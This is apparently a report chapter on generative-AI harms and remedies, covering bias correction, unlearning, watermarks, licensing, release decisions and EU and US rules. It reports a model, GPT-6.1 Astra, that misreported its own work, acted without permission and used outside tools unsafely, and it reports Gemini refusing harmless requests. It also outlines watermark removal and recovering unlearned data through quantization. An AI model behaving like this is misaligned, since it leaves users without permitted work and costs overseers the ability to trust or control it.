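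Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford called OpenAI's hidden rewriting of prompts "a sticking plaster". Casey Fiesler, who studies AI ethics at the University of Colorado Boulder, agreed that the model was as biased as before, but said in The Daily Beast's *Image Generators Like DALL-E Are Mimicking Our Worst Biases* that the change was better than nothing. Fiesler's view seems right for representational harm, because a picture affects the people who see it, whatever the model would have drawn without the rewriting. Hiding the rewriting is harder to defend, because users who don't know about it can't tell which parts of the picture came from their request. OpenAI kept the general method for DALL-E 3, with the language model GPT-4 rewriting the prompts, according to Tech Policy Press' *Shining a Light on "Shadow Prompting"*.

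Such a correction can go badly wrong, as it did with Gemini. In February 2024, Google gave the chatbot the ability to generate pictures of people. Within three weeks, users were sharing images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and complaining that Gemini refused to draw white people (Gizmodo, 2024). Google stopped Gemini from generating any images of people on 22 February and published an explanation the next day.

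In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024), a Google senior vice president, described two faults. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, but the tuning didn't allow for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. Raghavan did not say whether Google had changed the model, the prompts or both.

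Google tried to correct one harm, the under-representation of some groups, but caused two others. The pictures misrepresented history, and the refusals left out a group altogether. A picture of a Black Nazi soldier also makes a group that the Nazis persecuted look responsible for Nazi crimes.

Google's aim was reasonable for a request like "someone walking a dog", which leaves the person's ethnicity open. A request for "a white veterinarian with a dog" specifies it, and a request for a German soldier in 1943 largely determines it through the setting. A rule that adds diversity whenever the prompt doesn't mention race handles the first two requests correctly but fails on the third. That failure would score well on tests that only count how many groups appear, so a developer also needs to test prompts for which little or no variation would be accurate.

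Baum and Villasenor (2024) doubted that changing prompts would be enough to correct image models, and raised more diverse training data as an alternative. Google's repair took about six months. In August 2024, the company began to let users generate pictures of people again with a newer image model, at first only for paying users.

### Retraining and unlearning

A developer can correct the training data and train again. OpenAI did this before releasing DALL-E 2, after its filter for explicit images removed more pictures of women than of men. According to The Decoder, the filter had changed the frequency of the word "woman" in the data by 14% and "man" by 6%. OpenAI gave the remaining pictures of women more weight in training, which reduced both changes to about 1%. It also removed near-duplicate images so that the model would memorise fewer of its training images.

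For a model already in use, the same work means training a replacement. That can take months and a lot of computing power, and the new version may have new faults. SDXL, for example, drew a smaller share of women than earlier Stable Diffusion versions. If the old model has open weights, people who downloaded it can keep using it.

Removing a single novel is even harder. Unlearning aims to leave a model as it would have been if it had never trained on that novel. The surest method is to delete the book from the data and retrain from scratch, but no developer will readily do that for each author who complains. A developer could instead split the data into parts before training and train a separate model on each, so that removing a book would mean retraining only one model. This works for some small systems. Large language models learn much of what they know by combining patterns from all their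 data, so splitting it would probably make them considerably worse.

Removing a book from a finished model is difficult because training on each text adjusts the same parameters, so no separate part of the model holds the book. Quotations, reviews and plot summaries also remain in the rest of the training data, and an author who wants the book removed may not want the developer to erase every review of it. The result is hard to check because a model that refuses to continue the first page may still produce the text when someone supplies a longer opening.

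In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) of Microsoft tried to make a small Llama 2 model forget the Harry Potter books by training it to replace details specific to them with generic alternatives. This took about one hour on a graphics processor, compared with more than 184,000 hours for the original training, and the model then seemed to know little about Harry Potter. But in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, Lynch and colleagues (2024) extracted more of that knowledge than the first tests had suggested remained.

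*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025) found an even simpler way to recover unlearned material, which is to round the model's parameters. This is called quantization, and people routinely do it to save memory. After unlearning with methods designed to preserve their general abilities, models retained an average of 21% of the material they were supposed to forget, but 83% once their parameters were rounded to four bits each. These methods change the parameters only slightly, to avoid damaging the model's other abilities, and rounding can cancel such small changes.

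Current unlearning therefore works more like an output filter than deletion. That may be enough for a publisher that only wants a chatbot to stop reproducing its books, but it does little for a writer who objects to the training itself, because the model's other outputs still benefit from the writer's work.

### Watermarks and signed records

Marking a deepfake can help people find out where the file came from, but it doesn't make the deepfake less convincing to watch. The two main methods are watermarks and signed provenance records. A watermark is a pattern hidden in the content. A signed provenance record is information attached to the file, with a cryptographic signature that shows whether anyone has altered it.

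SynthID, Google's watermark, works differently for different media. In a picture, one neural network changes the pixels too slightly for people to notice, and another detects the pattern. In text, the software uses a secret key to favour some of the plausible next words over others. The mark can't be detected from a single word, but over several sentences the favoured words appear more often than chance would explain. The mark is weak in a one-word factual answer, because there are few plausible alternatives.

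The usual standard for signed records is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. A camera or image generator records how it made a file, calculates a short digital fingerprint of the contents, and signs both. If someone edits the picture without updating the record, the fingerprint no longer matches. The record describes only the file's origin, so it can be accurate even when the picture is misleading.

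A developer can start watermarking a model's new output almost immediately, but earlier output stays unmarked, as does material from developers that don't use watermarks. People who run an open-weight model on their own computers can often delete the code that adds the watermark, as they could with early versions of Stable Diffusion.

Watermarks usually survive ordinary cropping and compression, but they are weaker against deliberate attack. In 2025, researchers at the University of Waterloo presented UnMarker, a tool that removes watermarks from images without requiring any knowledge of how the developer added them. They reported that it removed 79% of SynthID marks, a figure Google disputed. Signed records are easier to remove, since a screenshot creates a new file without one.

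Even an intact mark helps viewers only if platforms display it. In October 2025, the Washington Post uploaded a fake video made with OpenAI's Sora, which carried a C2PA record, to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real, in a notice in its description. The same month, the publication Indicator reported that five platforms had correctly labelled only about 30% of its 516 test posts. Several of these well-known platforms had publicly promised to label AI content, and they may have improved since then.

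Microsoft's *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) compared 60 combinations of signed records, watermarks and fingerprints. It favoured linking a signed record to a watermark, so that software can recover the record if a platform strips it from the file. The report also warns of an attack in which someone makes a trivial AI edit to a genuine photograph so that platforms label it as AI-generated. Better labels could therefore make real footage easier to dismiss.

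Marks that identify content as AI-generated are least useful against the frauds that cause individuals the largest losses, such as phone calls that use a cloned voice. A mother who hears her daughter's cloned voice on the phone has no file to inspect and little time to investigate.

### Opt-outs and licences

Many developers have offered creators an opt-out, under which the developer uses a work unless its owner objects. In May 2024, OpenAI announced Media Manager, a tool that would let creators identify their works and say whether OpenAI could train on them. OpenAI planned to have the tool in place by 2025 but missed that date, and it seems not to have released the tool since.

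OpenAI had a form for artists who wanted their images left out of future training, but they had to submit each image separately, with a description. The illustrator with 300 pictures in LAION-5B would have had to do this 300 times, then find the equivalent form at every other developer.

Stability AI agreed that when it trained Stable Diffusion 3, it would honour objections collected by Spawning, a start-up that let people search LAION-5B for their work. Spawning reported about 80 million withdrawn images by March 2023. That was under 2% of the image-text pairs in LAION-5B, and the withdrawals did not affect earlier versions of the model, which anyone could already download.

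An opt-out relies on people to object when they may not know that a developer has their pictures. An opt-in requires the developer to ask first. The publisher HarperCollins asked each author for permission when it licensed some non-fiction books to a technology company, reportedly Microsoft, in 2024. The reported price for three years' use was $5,000 a book, half of it for the author. That is more than the roughly $3,000 a work in Anthropic's piracy settlement.

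In most large deals, the money goes to whoever controls the rights, who is often not the person who made the work. News Corp's 2024 agreement with OpenAI was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. Reddit reportedly receives about $60 million a year from Google for access to posts that its users wrote without pay. The academic publisher Taylor & Francis licensed its catalogue to Microsoft, and some of its authors complained that nobody had asked them or let them refuse.

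Developers gain too, because a licence brings reliable access to new material and removes the risk of a lawsuit over it. Large developers can afford licences more easily than small developers can. Independent illustrators gain least, because they have no catalogue large enough to interest a developer and usually nobody to negotiate for them.

### Preventing the next harm and repairing the last

Most of these remedies are meant to prevent a recurrence and do not help people already harmed. Apple's suspension did not correct the belief of anyone who had read that Mangione shot himself, and a better system prompt for Grok did not compensate the people its posts had insulted. If Wolf River Electric lost contracts because of a false AI Overview, removing the overview will not restore them.

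Repairing the harm requires the developer to get a correction to the people who saw the false statement, delete copies it should not have, or pay compensation. Companies seldom offer money until a court or the threat of legal action forces them to. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for false answers in AI Overviews (Bonk, *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*, 2026). Google is contesting the ruling (MediaPost, *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims*, 2026).

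A company can correct its system without compensating the people it harmed, and the reverse also happens. Air Canada noted its chatbot's mistake for correction but didn't refund Jake Moffatt until a tribunal ordered it to pay. Anthropic's settlement compensates authors for the piracy of their books but doesn't require the company to ask them before training on copies it buys.

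## Release decisions under commercial pressure

Developers often knew about a fault before releasing a product they later had to correct. They could have delayed the release or started with fewer users, but a competitor was often about to launch something similar.

### Four ways to release a model

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, describes six levels of access to a model, from fully closed to fully open. Most arguments about release concern four choices. A developer can:

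- withhold the model, perhaps while publishing a paper about it
- give staged access, starting with a small group and letting in more people over time
- launch it to everyone through a website or app, but keep the model itself on the company's computers
- publish its weights, so that anyone can download and run it

*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends releasing a model to a few selected deployers first, which gives the developer more time to find faults and is likely to limit the damage they do. A company can restrict or switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't do that with published weights. When OpenAI's Sam Altman delayed an open-weight model in July 2025 for more safety tests, he wrote that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back", according to Samaa TV's *OpenAI shocks developers with surprise delay of open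 model*.

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) notes that developers who publish a model's weights may keep other components private. If they withhold the training data, an illustrator can download the model and still not know whether it was trained on her pictures.

### The case for releasing early

OpenAI calls its approach iterative deployment. The argument for it is that real users find faults that a company's testers miss, that society adapts better to several small changes than to one big one, and that rivals will release similar models anyway.

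Real users do find new faults. After a week of public use, Microsoft reported that its Bing chatbot could go wrong in conversations of 15 or more questions, and that it had not fully expected people to chat with Bing for entertainment. But a few thousand testers might have revealed the same things. Feedback also comes from users, while Li and colleagues found that most generative AI incidents harmed people who weren't using the system. For example, a user who enjoys a fake video of a dead comedian has no reason to report it, and the comedian's daughter may not have an account from which to complain.

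Society has adapted somewhat, but slowly. Lawyers were still filing invented citations three years after Mata v. Avianca. Adapting also takes time and money, often from people who gain nothing from the product. Within a week of ChatGPT's launch, the programming site Stack Overflow banned answers written with it because its volunteers couldn't keep up with the plausible but wrong ones. If people need time to adapt, companies have a reason to release products gradually and with warning.

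Among the arguments for releasing a model quickly, the claim that rivals will release theirs anyway has the best evidence behind it. Anthropic trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research, but OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and Anthropic followed with Claude in March 2023. One company's restraint delayed the public release of such chatbots very little. However, the claim is partly self-fulfilling, because each launch gives other companies a reason to hurry. It is also a weaker excuse for a company that releases first than for one that follows a rival.

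OpenAI now proposes shared rules to deal with commercial pressure. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, write that competition "drives progress" but ask for common safety standards. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises their argument that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground to competitors.

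Even if all three premises are true, they show only that early release may do more good than harm overall. They don't explain why people who never agreed to take part should be harmed while the company learns. Drug companies also learn from wide use of their products, but they first test them on people who have consented. A developer could answer this objection by compensating the people its product harms, but companies seldom do so voluntarily.

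### GPT-2 and Stable Diffusion

In February 2019, OpenAI announced a text model called GPT-2 but withheld the full version, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It published a version about a twelfth of the size, then larger ones in May and August. Two recent graduates of Brown University built their own copy of the full model that August, with about $50,000 of free cloud computing. OpenAI released the original in November and reported no strong evidence of misuse.

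OpenAI was under no pressure from a rival product to release GPT-2. Some researchers dismissed the delay as a publicity stunt because nothing terrible followed. The lack of visible harm is weak evidence either way, because GPT-2 wrote rather badly by later standards and people who post fake text don't usually announce it. The Brown graduates' copy is more informative because it shows that withholding a model can delay access to the technology by months without preventing it.

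OpenAI was also cautious with its image generator DALL-E 2, which it put behind a waiting list in April 2022. Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion on 22 August, and five weeks later OpenAI dropped the waiting list. OpenAI credited the change to improved safety systems, and only the timing suggests that Stable Diffusion forced it.

Stability AI's licence prohibited harmful uses, and its software included a filter for sexual images. Users could remove the filter by changing a little code, and nobody could supervise what they did on their own computers. In November 2022 the company trained Stable Diffusion 2.0 on data with most of the explicit images removed. Many users complained and kept using version 1.5. If the model had been available only through a hosted service, the company could have retired the old version for everyone.

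Open weights also had benefits. Seshadri and colleagues could compare Stable Diffusion's output with its training captions only because both the model and the data were public. Outsiders know much less about DALL-E 2.

### Galactica, ChatGPT, Bing and Bard

On 15 November 2022, Meta released Galactica, a model trained on 48 million scientific papers, textbooks and other documents. Meta invited people to use it to summarise research and write encyclopedia articles, but warned that the output could be unreliable. Scientists soon posted examples of its output, including invented papers credited to real researchers and an article on the history of bears in space. Meta took the demonstration offline after three days but left the model's weights available.

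Thirteen days later OpenAI launched ChatGPT. In the announcement, OpenAI acknowledged that the chatbot "sometimes writes plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers", which was the main complaint against Galactica. ChatGPT stayed online and had a million users within five days.

The difference seems to lie in what each company promised. Meta offered Galactica as a source of scientific knowledge, so an invented paper defeated its purpose. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to refuse some requests, and people used it for poems, emails and code as well as facts. Many users found it useful despite its errors. The comparison suggests that a product's popularity affects whether a company withdraws it over a known fault, though it doesn't show that ChatGPT made fewer errors than Galactica.

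Microsoft, which had invested heavily in OpenAI, put a chatbot into its Bing search engine on 7 February 2023. The previous November, testers had complained on a Microsoft forum about rude replies from an earlier version. In February the chatbot told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose to leave his wife, and it threatened other users. Ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited conversations to five questions, then gradually relaxed the limit. In June, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against releasing the chatbot without more training.

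Google announced its chatbot, Bard, the day before Microsoft's launch. A promotional clip included a false claim about the James Webb space telescope, and the market value of Google's parent company fell by about $100 billion in a day. Google nevertheless opened Bard to the public on 21 March, with a waiting list, and labelled it an experiment.

In April 2023, Bloomberg reported on internal messages in which employees who had tested Google's Bard objected to its release. One called it "a pathological liar" and another wrote that it was "worse than useless: please do not launch". Some of its answers about scuba diving could have killed someone. The New York Times reported that two Google reviewers had tried to stop the release, and that the director of their group had altered their risk assessment. The director told the Times that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added more risks.

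These warnings are good evidence that Google knew Bard often stated falsehoods. They are weaker evidence that the launch was unreasonable, because large companies have employees who object to most launches and reporters quote the most striking messages. Google also kept more control than Stability AI had, since it could change Bard at any time.

### Sora 2

OpenAI released Sora 2, a video model with its own social media app, on 30 September 2025. AP's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026) describes it as an attempt to win some of the attention, and potentially the advertising money, that goes to TikTok, YouTube and Instagram. Meta had launched Vibes, a feed of AI videos, five days earlier.

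The app let users depict living people only if those people had opted in by recording themselves and deciding who could use their likeness, but it allowed copyrighted characters unless their owners opted out. According to the Wall Street Journal, OpenAI told studios about the opt-out rule shortly before the launch and would not accept a blanket objection covering all of a studio's work. Videos of SpongeBob and Pikachu soon filled the feed. On 3 October Altman promised rights holders more detailed control, closer to the opt-in rule for faces. OpenAI already had that rule, so it could presumably have started with something similar for characters.

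Dead people had neither protection at first, because OpenAI allowed videos of historical figures. Users made clips of Martin Luther King Jr., Michael Jackson and Mister Rogers. Zelda Williams, daughter of the comedian Robin Williams, publicly asked people to stop sending her AI videos of him. In mid-October, OpenAI paused videos of King at his estate's request and added another opt-out, which let the representatives of other recently deceased figures ask for their removal. AP notes that OpenAI acted only after an outcry from families' estates and an actors' union.

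False news was also easy to make. That October, NewsGuard asked Sora for videos supporting 20 false claims and got convincing ones for 16. OpenAI could have run such a test in an afternoon before the launch, though it may have done so and judged the risk acceptable.

In December 2025 Disney agreed to license characters such as Mickey Mouse to OpenAI and to take a $1 billion stake in the company. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) reports that the deal was entirely in stock warrants, with no cash licensing fee. Within the previous three months, OpenAI had launched an app that let people use characters without permission. It is hard to say whether the early videos hurt OpenAI's negotiations or helped them by showing demand.

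OpenAI's Sora app reached the top of the US App Store soon after launch, but demand didn't last. Downloads in December were 32% below November's, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026). *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* reports about a million daily users at the peak, under half that soon afterwards, and losses of roughly $1 million a day. On 24 March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* lists 26 April as the closing date for the app and 24 September for outside developers' access.

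Most reports attribute Sora's closure to financial reasons. The Verge, as quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator*, reported that Sora used a lot of computing power without earning enough to justify it. OpenAI published advice on using Sora safely the day before it announced the closure, which suggests that safety was not the reason. Closing the app did not remove the videos people had already copied to other sites, and campaigners criticised OpenAI for offering no redress for the harm those videos caused.

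### Grok's image editing

Elon Musk's company xAI had repeated warnings that Grok would produce sexualized images of real people. In May 2025, 404 Media reported that people on X were asking Grok to undress women in photographs, and that it often produced pictures of them in underwear or bikinis. In August, a journalist at the Verge found that Grok's video tool produced topless clips of Taylor Swift without a request for nudity.

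On 29 December 2025, X offered its users a feature for altering real photos with Grok, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. Users digitally undressed people with it, and Grok posted the results in public replies. Atherton dates the database's incident from 25 December, so the problem may have started slightly earlier. Musk reposted AI-generated pictures of himself and Bill Gates in bikinis, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*.

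The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, used AI to help analyse a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok made between 29 December and 8 January. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the CCDH classed 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, as sexualised, which implies about three million in total. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, from which the CCDH estimated a total of more than 23,000. Because 101 is a small number of cases, sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, and mistakes about age could widen it.

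The New York Times analysed 525,000 images that Grok posted from 1 to 7 January. One AI model picked out pictures of women, another judged whether they were sexual, and reporters checked a selection by hand, according to the article in the records of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026). The newspaper estimated that Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, or 200,000 a day. This is reasonably close to the CCDH's estimate of 270,000 a day, which also included images of men and children.

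Neither figure is a count of victims. The CCDH classed pictures of people in swimwear or underwear as sexualised, and Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* notes that the CCDH did not assess consent. Some of the people pictured may also have been invented. But many were clearly real. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* names Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, among them, and describes a schoolgirl's selfie that somebody turned into a picture of her in a bikini. On 15 January, 29% of the sampled sexualised images of children were still accessible on X. Even after X removed a post, the picture remained available at its direct URL.

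xAI limited the feature to paying users on 9 January, eleven days after the launch. On 14 January it added technical barriers to undressing people. Particle.news also lists a ban on editing real people into revealing clothes and a block in places where such images are illegal. The first measure reduced the number of users but left the tool available to anyone who paid. X's own statement put the responsibility on users, warning that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences.

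A ban on images of people in revealing clothes also doesn't prevent other false images. On 7 January, after the shooting of Renee Good in Minneapolis, people asked Grok to "unmask" an immigration agent whose face was covered. Atherton records that the invented faces reportedly led people to misidentify and harass someone online.

Indonesia and Malaysia were the first countries to block Grok. Ofcom, the UK regulator, opened an investigation in January that could lead to a fine of £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). California's attorney general and the European Commission opened their own investigations that month. Ofcom published an update on the case as late as October, in *Monitoring X’s response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest* (2026).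 xAI had changed the product within sixteen days, so public anger and the threat of a ban worked much faster than the formal process.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model due to appear in ChatGPT and the company's coding tool, Codex, in October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, called it a rare case of a major developer dropping a release over safety. The model was better than its predecessor at long tasks but less honest with users about what it had done. It also proceeded without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe.

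Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, confirmed that a new model the company shelved "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and reporting its work, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*. The announcement came just before OpenAI's developer conference, when it was awkward for the company to have no new model.

OpenAI had already slowed the release of its previous model, GPT-6 Astra. In August it told Axios that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). In September it gave the model first to a limited set of organisations, with paying users to follow within days. It also paused some training for two weeks after an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*). Anthropic had just insisted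 it didn't need to slow down, and both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026).

OpenAI therefore held back GPT-6.1 Astra while its main rival kept going, which is evidence that competitive pressure doesn't always determine release decisions. But the model's faults were also bad for business, because companies will stop paying for an AI agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did on their systems. Those faults would have harmed OpenAI's customers, whereas Sora and Grok mostly harmed people who weren't customers, so the decision is weaker evidence of how OpenAI would treat a popular product that harms outsiders.

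Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company shouldn't be the one to make it. The next company to face the same choice might decide differently, and outsiders might never learn there was a choice.

### Have these harms ever stopped a launch?

Fears about misinformation, bias and copyright have delayed launches, particularly before ChatGPT set off a rush to release. In May 2022, Google withheld its image model Imagen, citing the risk of misuse and the model's tendency to draw lighter-skinned people and Western gender stereotypes. Six months later it offered some users a very limited version. In January 2023, Google researchers said they had no plans to release the music model MusicLM, partly because about 1% of its output closely copied training recordings. Google let the public try it that May. OpenAI has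 held back its voice-cloning tool, Voice Engine, for longer. It announced the tool in March 2024 but limited access to a small group because of the risk of impersonation, and a year later it still had not released the tool widely.

These cases suggest that a developer will wait to release a product when the harm is obvious and the product isn't central to its business. There seems to be no public case of a large developer permanently abandoning a major chatbot or image generator because it stated falsehoods, exaggerated stereotypes or trained on work without consent. Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people only after launching it. But if a company quietly dropped a model for such reasons, there would be no public record.

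The formal rules that can block a release mostly concern dangers other than the harms in this report. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assesses twelve companies' frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists its tracked risks as biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. To be added, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Stereotyped pictures would not qualify because stereotypes are old and their effects build up slowly. OpenAI could regard the use of creative work without consent as remediable because a copyright owner can sue for money.

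In the same update, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and left it to usage rules and investigations of misuse. The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI later published to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, does list harmful manipulation as a risk. That category could cover a chatbot built to mislead voters, but probably not one that guesses when asked for someone's birthday.

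GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest to an exception, since a false report of its own work is a false statement to the user. Ordinary factual errors seem to carry less weight. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November even though it guessed more often than GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis' test.

### How good is the evidence of commercial motive?

Internal documents are the best evidence of why a company released something, followed by testimony and named insiders, then anonymous sources. Timing alone is weak evidence, because companies in the same industry often launch similar products at about the same time anyway.

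| Decision | Rival or deadline | Best evidence that it mattered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, staged (2019) | None obvious | None |
| Stable Diffusion, open weights (2022) | DALL-E 2 | Timing |
| ChatGPT, launched (2022) | Other companies' planned chatbots | Anonymous insiders |
| Bing chatbot, launched (2023) | Google | An internal email and the chief executive's public remarks |
| Bard, launched (2023) | ChatGPT and Bing | Internal messages, documents and staff interviews |
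| Sora 2, launched (2025) | TikTok and Meta's Vibes | News reports and timing |
| Grok image editing, launched (2025) | Other image generators | An anonymous source, on Musk's dislike of restrictions |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, cancelled (2026) | October launch date | Named official, on why OpenAI held back |

The evidence on Microsoft is unusually direct. The New York Times obtained an email in which Sam Schillace, one of many senior executives, called it an "absolutely fatal error" to worry then about things the company could fix later. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, who could decide when Bing launched, said of Google in a February 2023 interview, "I want people to know that we made them dance."

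People with knowledge of OpenAI told the New York Times that executives feared a rival chatbot would appear before ChatGPT, and that staff had about two weeks to prepare the release. Helen Toner, then on OpenAI's board, later said the board learned of the launch from Twitter. Hers is a named, first-hand account, but it concerns oversight rather than the motive for the release. In September 2024, former OpenAI researcher William Saunders made a more general claim, telling a US Senate subcommittee that the company had repeatedly put deployment ahead of rigorous testing.

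The role of commercial pressure is less clear in Grok's case. An unnamed source told CNN that Musk had been unhappy about restrictions on the image generator. Musk has long objected publicly to what he calls censorship, so he might have wanted fewer restrictions even if loosening them earned xAI nothing.

OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. This provision shows that OpenAI expected rivals to affect its decisions, but not that it has ever made such an adjustment. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that Altman has said shifting the company's focus towards safety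 will have a cost.

Pressure from competitors doesn't explain every careless release. Galactica had no obvious rival product, yet the research group that built it released it with a fault the group had described on the model's website.

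## What lawmakers and regulators have required

Most of the rules now in force for generative AI require companies to disclose information or remove content. Very few require a model to be more accurate or less biased. The EU's AI Act sets accuracy and bias requirements for high-risk uses such as hiring, but they don't apply until December 2027.

### Labels on AI-generated content

Labelling rules assume that people can protect themselves from a fake if they know what it is. Article 50 of the AI Act divides the work between providers (developers) and deployers. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* lists these duties:

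| Duty | Who | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious | Provider | 2 August 2026 |
| Put a machine-readable mark on generated text, images, audio and video | Provider | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Label deepfakes so that people can see or hear the label | Deployer | 2 August 2026 |
| Label AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it | Deployer | 2 August 2026 |

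Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) explains how to comply. It generally requires images, audio and video to carry both a signed record in the file and a hidden watermark, because neither is reliable enough alone. Plain text can't carry a signed record, so it needs only a watermark, and very short text needs none. The European Commission (2026) counted 266 signatories by 18 November, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI and Midjourney are not on the list and must show that they comply in some other way.

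The EU's labeling rule would help most against professionals who work openly. If Steve Kramer had commissioned his fake Biden calls in the EU after August 2026, a regulator could have fined him for the missing label without having to prove anything about votes. Most of the AI-generated ads in the US midterms would also have needed a label under this rule.

Labelling does much less to prevent fraud, since a criminal won't label a cloned voice. The Act also exempts personal, non-professional use, so someone who makes a deepfake for fun and posts it need not label it. Viewers then depend on the provider's hidden mark, which may not survive, and on a platform that checks for it.

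WITNESS (2026), a human rights group that helped draft the code, objects that it requires only a "made by AI" flag. A fuller record of where a file came from and how it was edited is optional. Without that record, a viewer may not be able to tell a real photograph with a small AI edit from an invented scene. WITNESS also points out that the code encourages, but does not require, developers of open-weight models to mark output.

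Labels don't address false answers from chatbots, because users already know that a machine wrote them.

### Disclosure of training data

Disclosure laws are meant to make developers reveal what they trained on, so that authors don't have to learn it from a journalist, as those whose books were in Books3 did. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content and adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respecting opt-outs. On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained stronger powers to enforce these duties, according to Massa, Grech and Scicluna (2026).

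A separate voluntary code covers the copyright policy. Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* explains that signatories promise not to get around effective technical protections when they crawl the web. They don't have to publish the policy.

Under the EU's template for the summary, developers must name the large public datasets they used and the top 10% of the websites they crawled, ranked by how much content they took. An illustrator whose drawings are in LAION-5B could learn that a developer had used that dataset and search it for her work. If the developer had crawled her small website directly, the site would probably fall below the cut-off and be left out of the summary.

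California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires a "high-level summary" of training datasets that covers twelve topics, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). One topic is whether the data include copyrighted material, though the law doesn't require a list of individual works.

xAI sued to block AB 2013 three days before it took effect. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes its argument that training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". It claims that the law forces it to speak, takes its trade secrets without compensation and is too vague. On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law, because xAI had not yet shown it was likely to win (Insurance Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026)). xAI appealed. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency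 (AB 2013)* (2026), from a campaign group that supports the law, expected a ruling later in the year.

A company's selection of material can be valuable even if it owns none of the works. CAIDP misses this part of xAI's argument when it finds it odd that xAI claims other people's works as its own secret. But a high-level summary reveals little about the selection. Developers may have more to fear from copyright lawsuits, since authors would learn whom to sue from a summary that named a pirate library.

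For creators, the main benefit of disclosure is that it could provide evidence otherwise available only in the developer's records. It might also discourage companies from using sources they would be embarrassed to name. But disclosure comes after the copying, so it doesn't give creators a chance to refuse.

### Removal within 48 hours

The US TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, allows criminal penalties for people who publish intimate images, real or AI-generated, without the subject's consent. Since 19 May 2026, platforms must also remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request, along with any identical copies they know of. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can seek up to $53,088 per violation. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) explains that the law broadly covers websites, apps and services that host users'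 content.

The FTC first sent warning letters to 12 companies whose "nudify" tools remove clothing from people in photographs. The FTC said the companies appeared to offer victims no way to request that the images be taken down.

The law helps victims because they no longer have to persuade a platform that an image matters. But a victim must first find the image, and others may save it before the two days are up. The law's definition of an intimate image generally requires nudity or sexual conduct, so it would not cover Grok's pictures of real women in bikinis or underwear.

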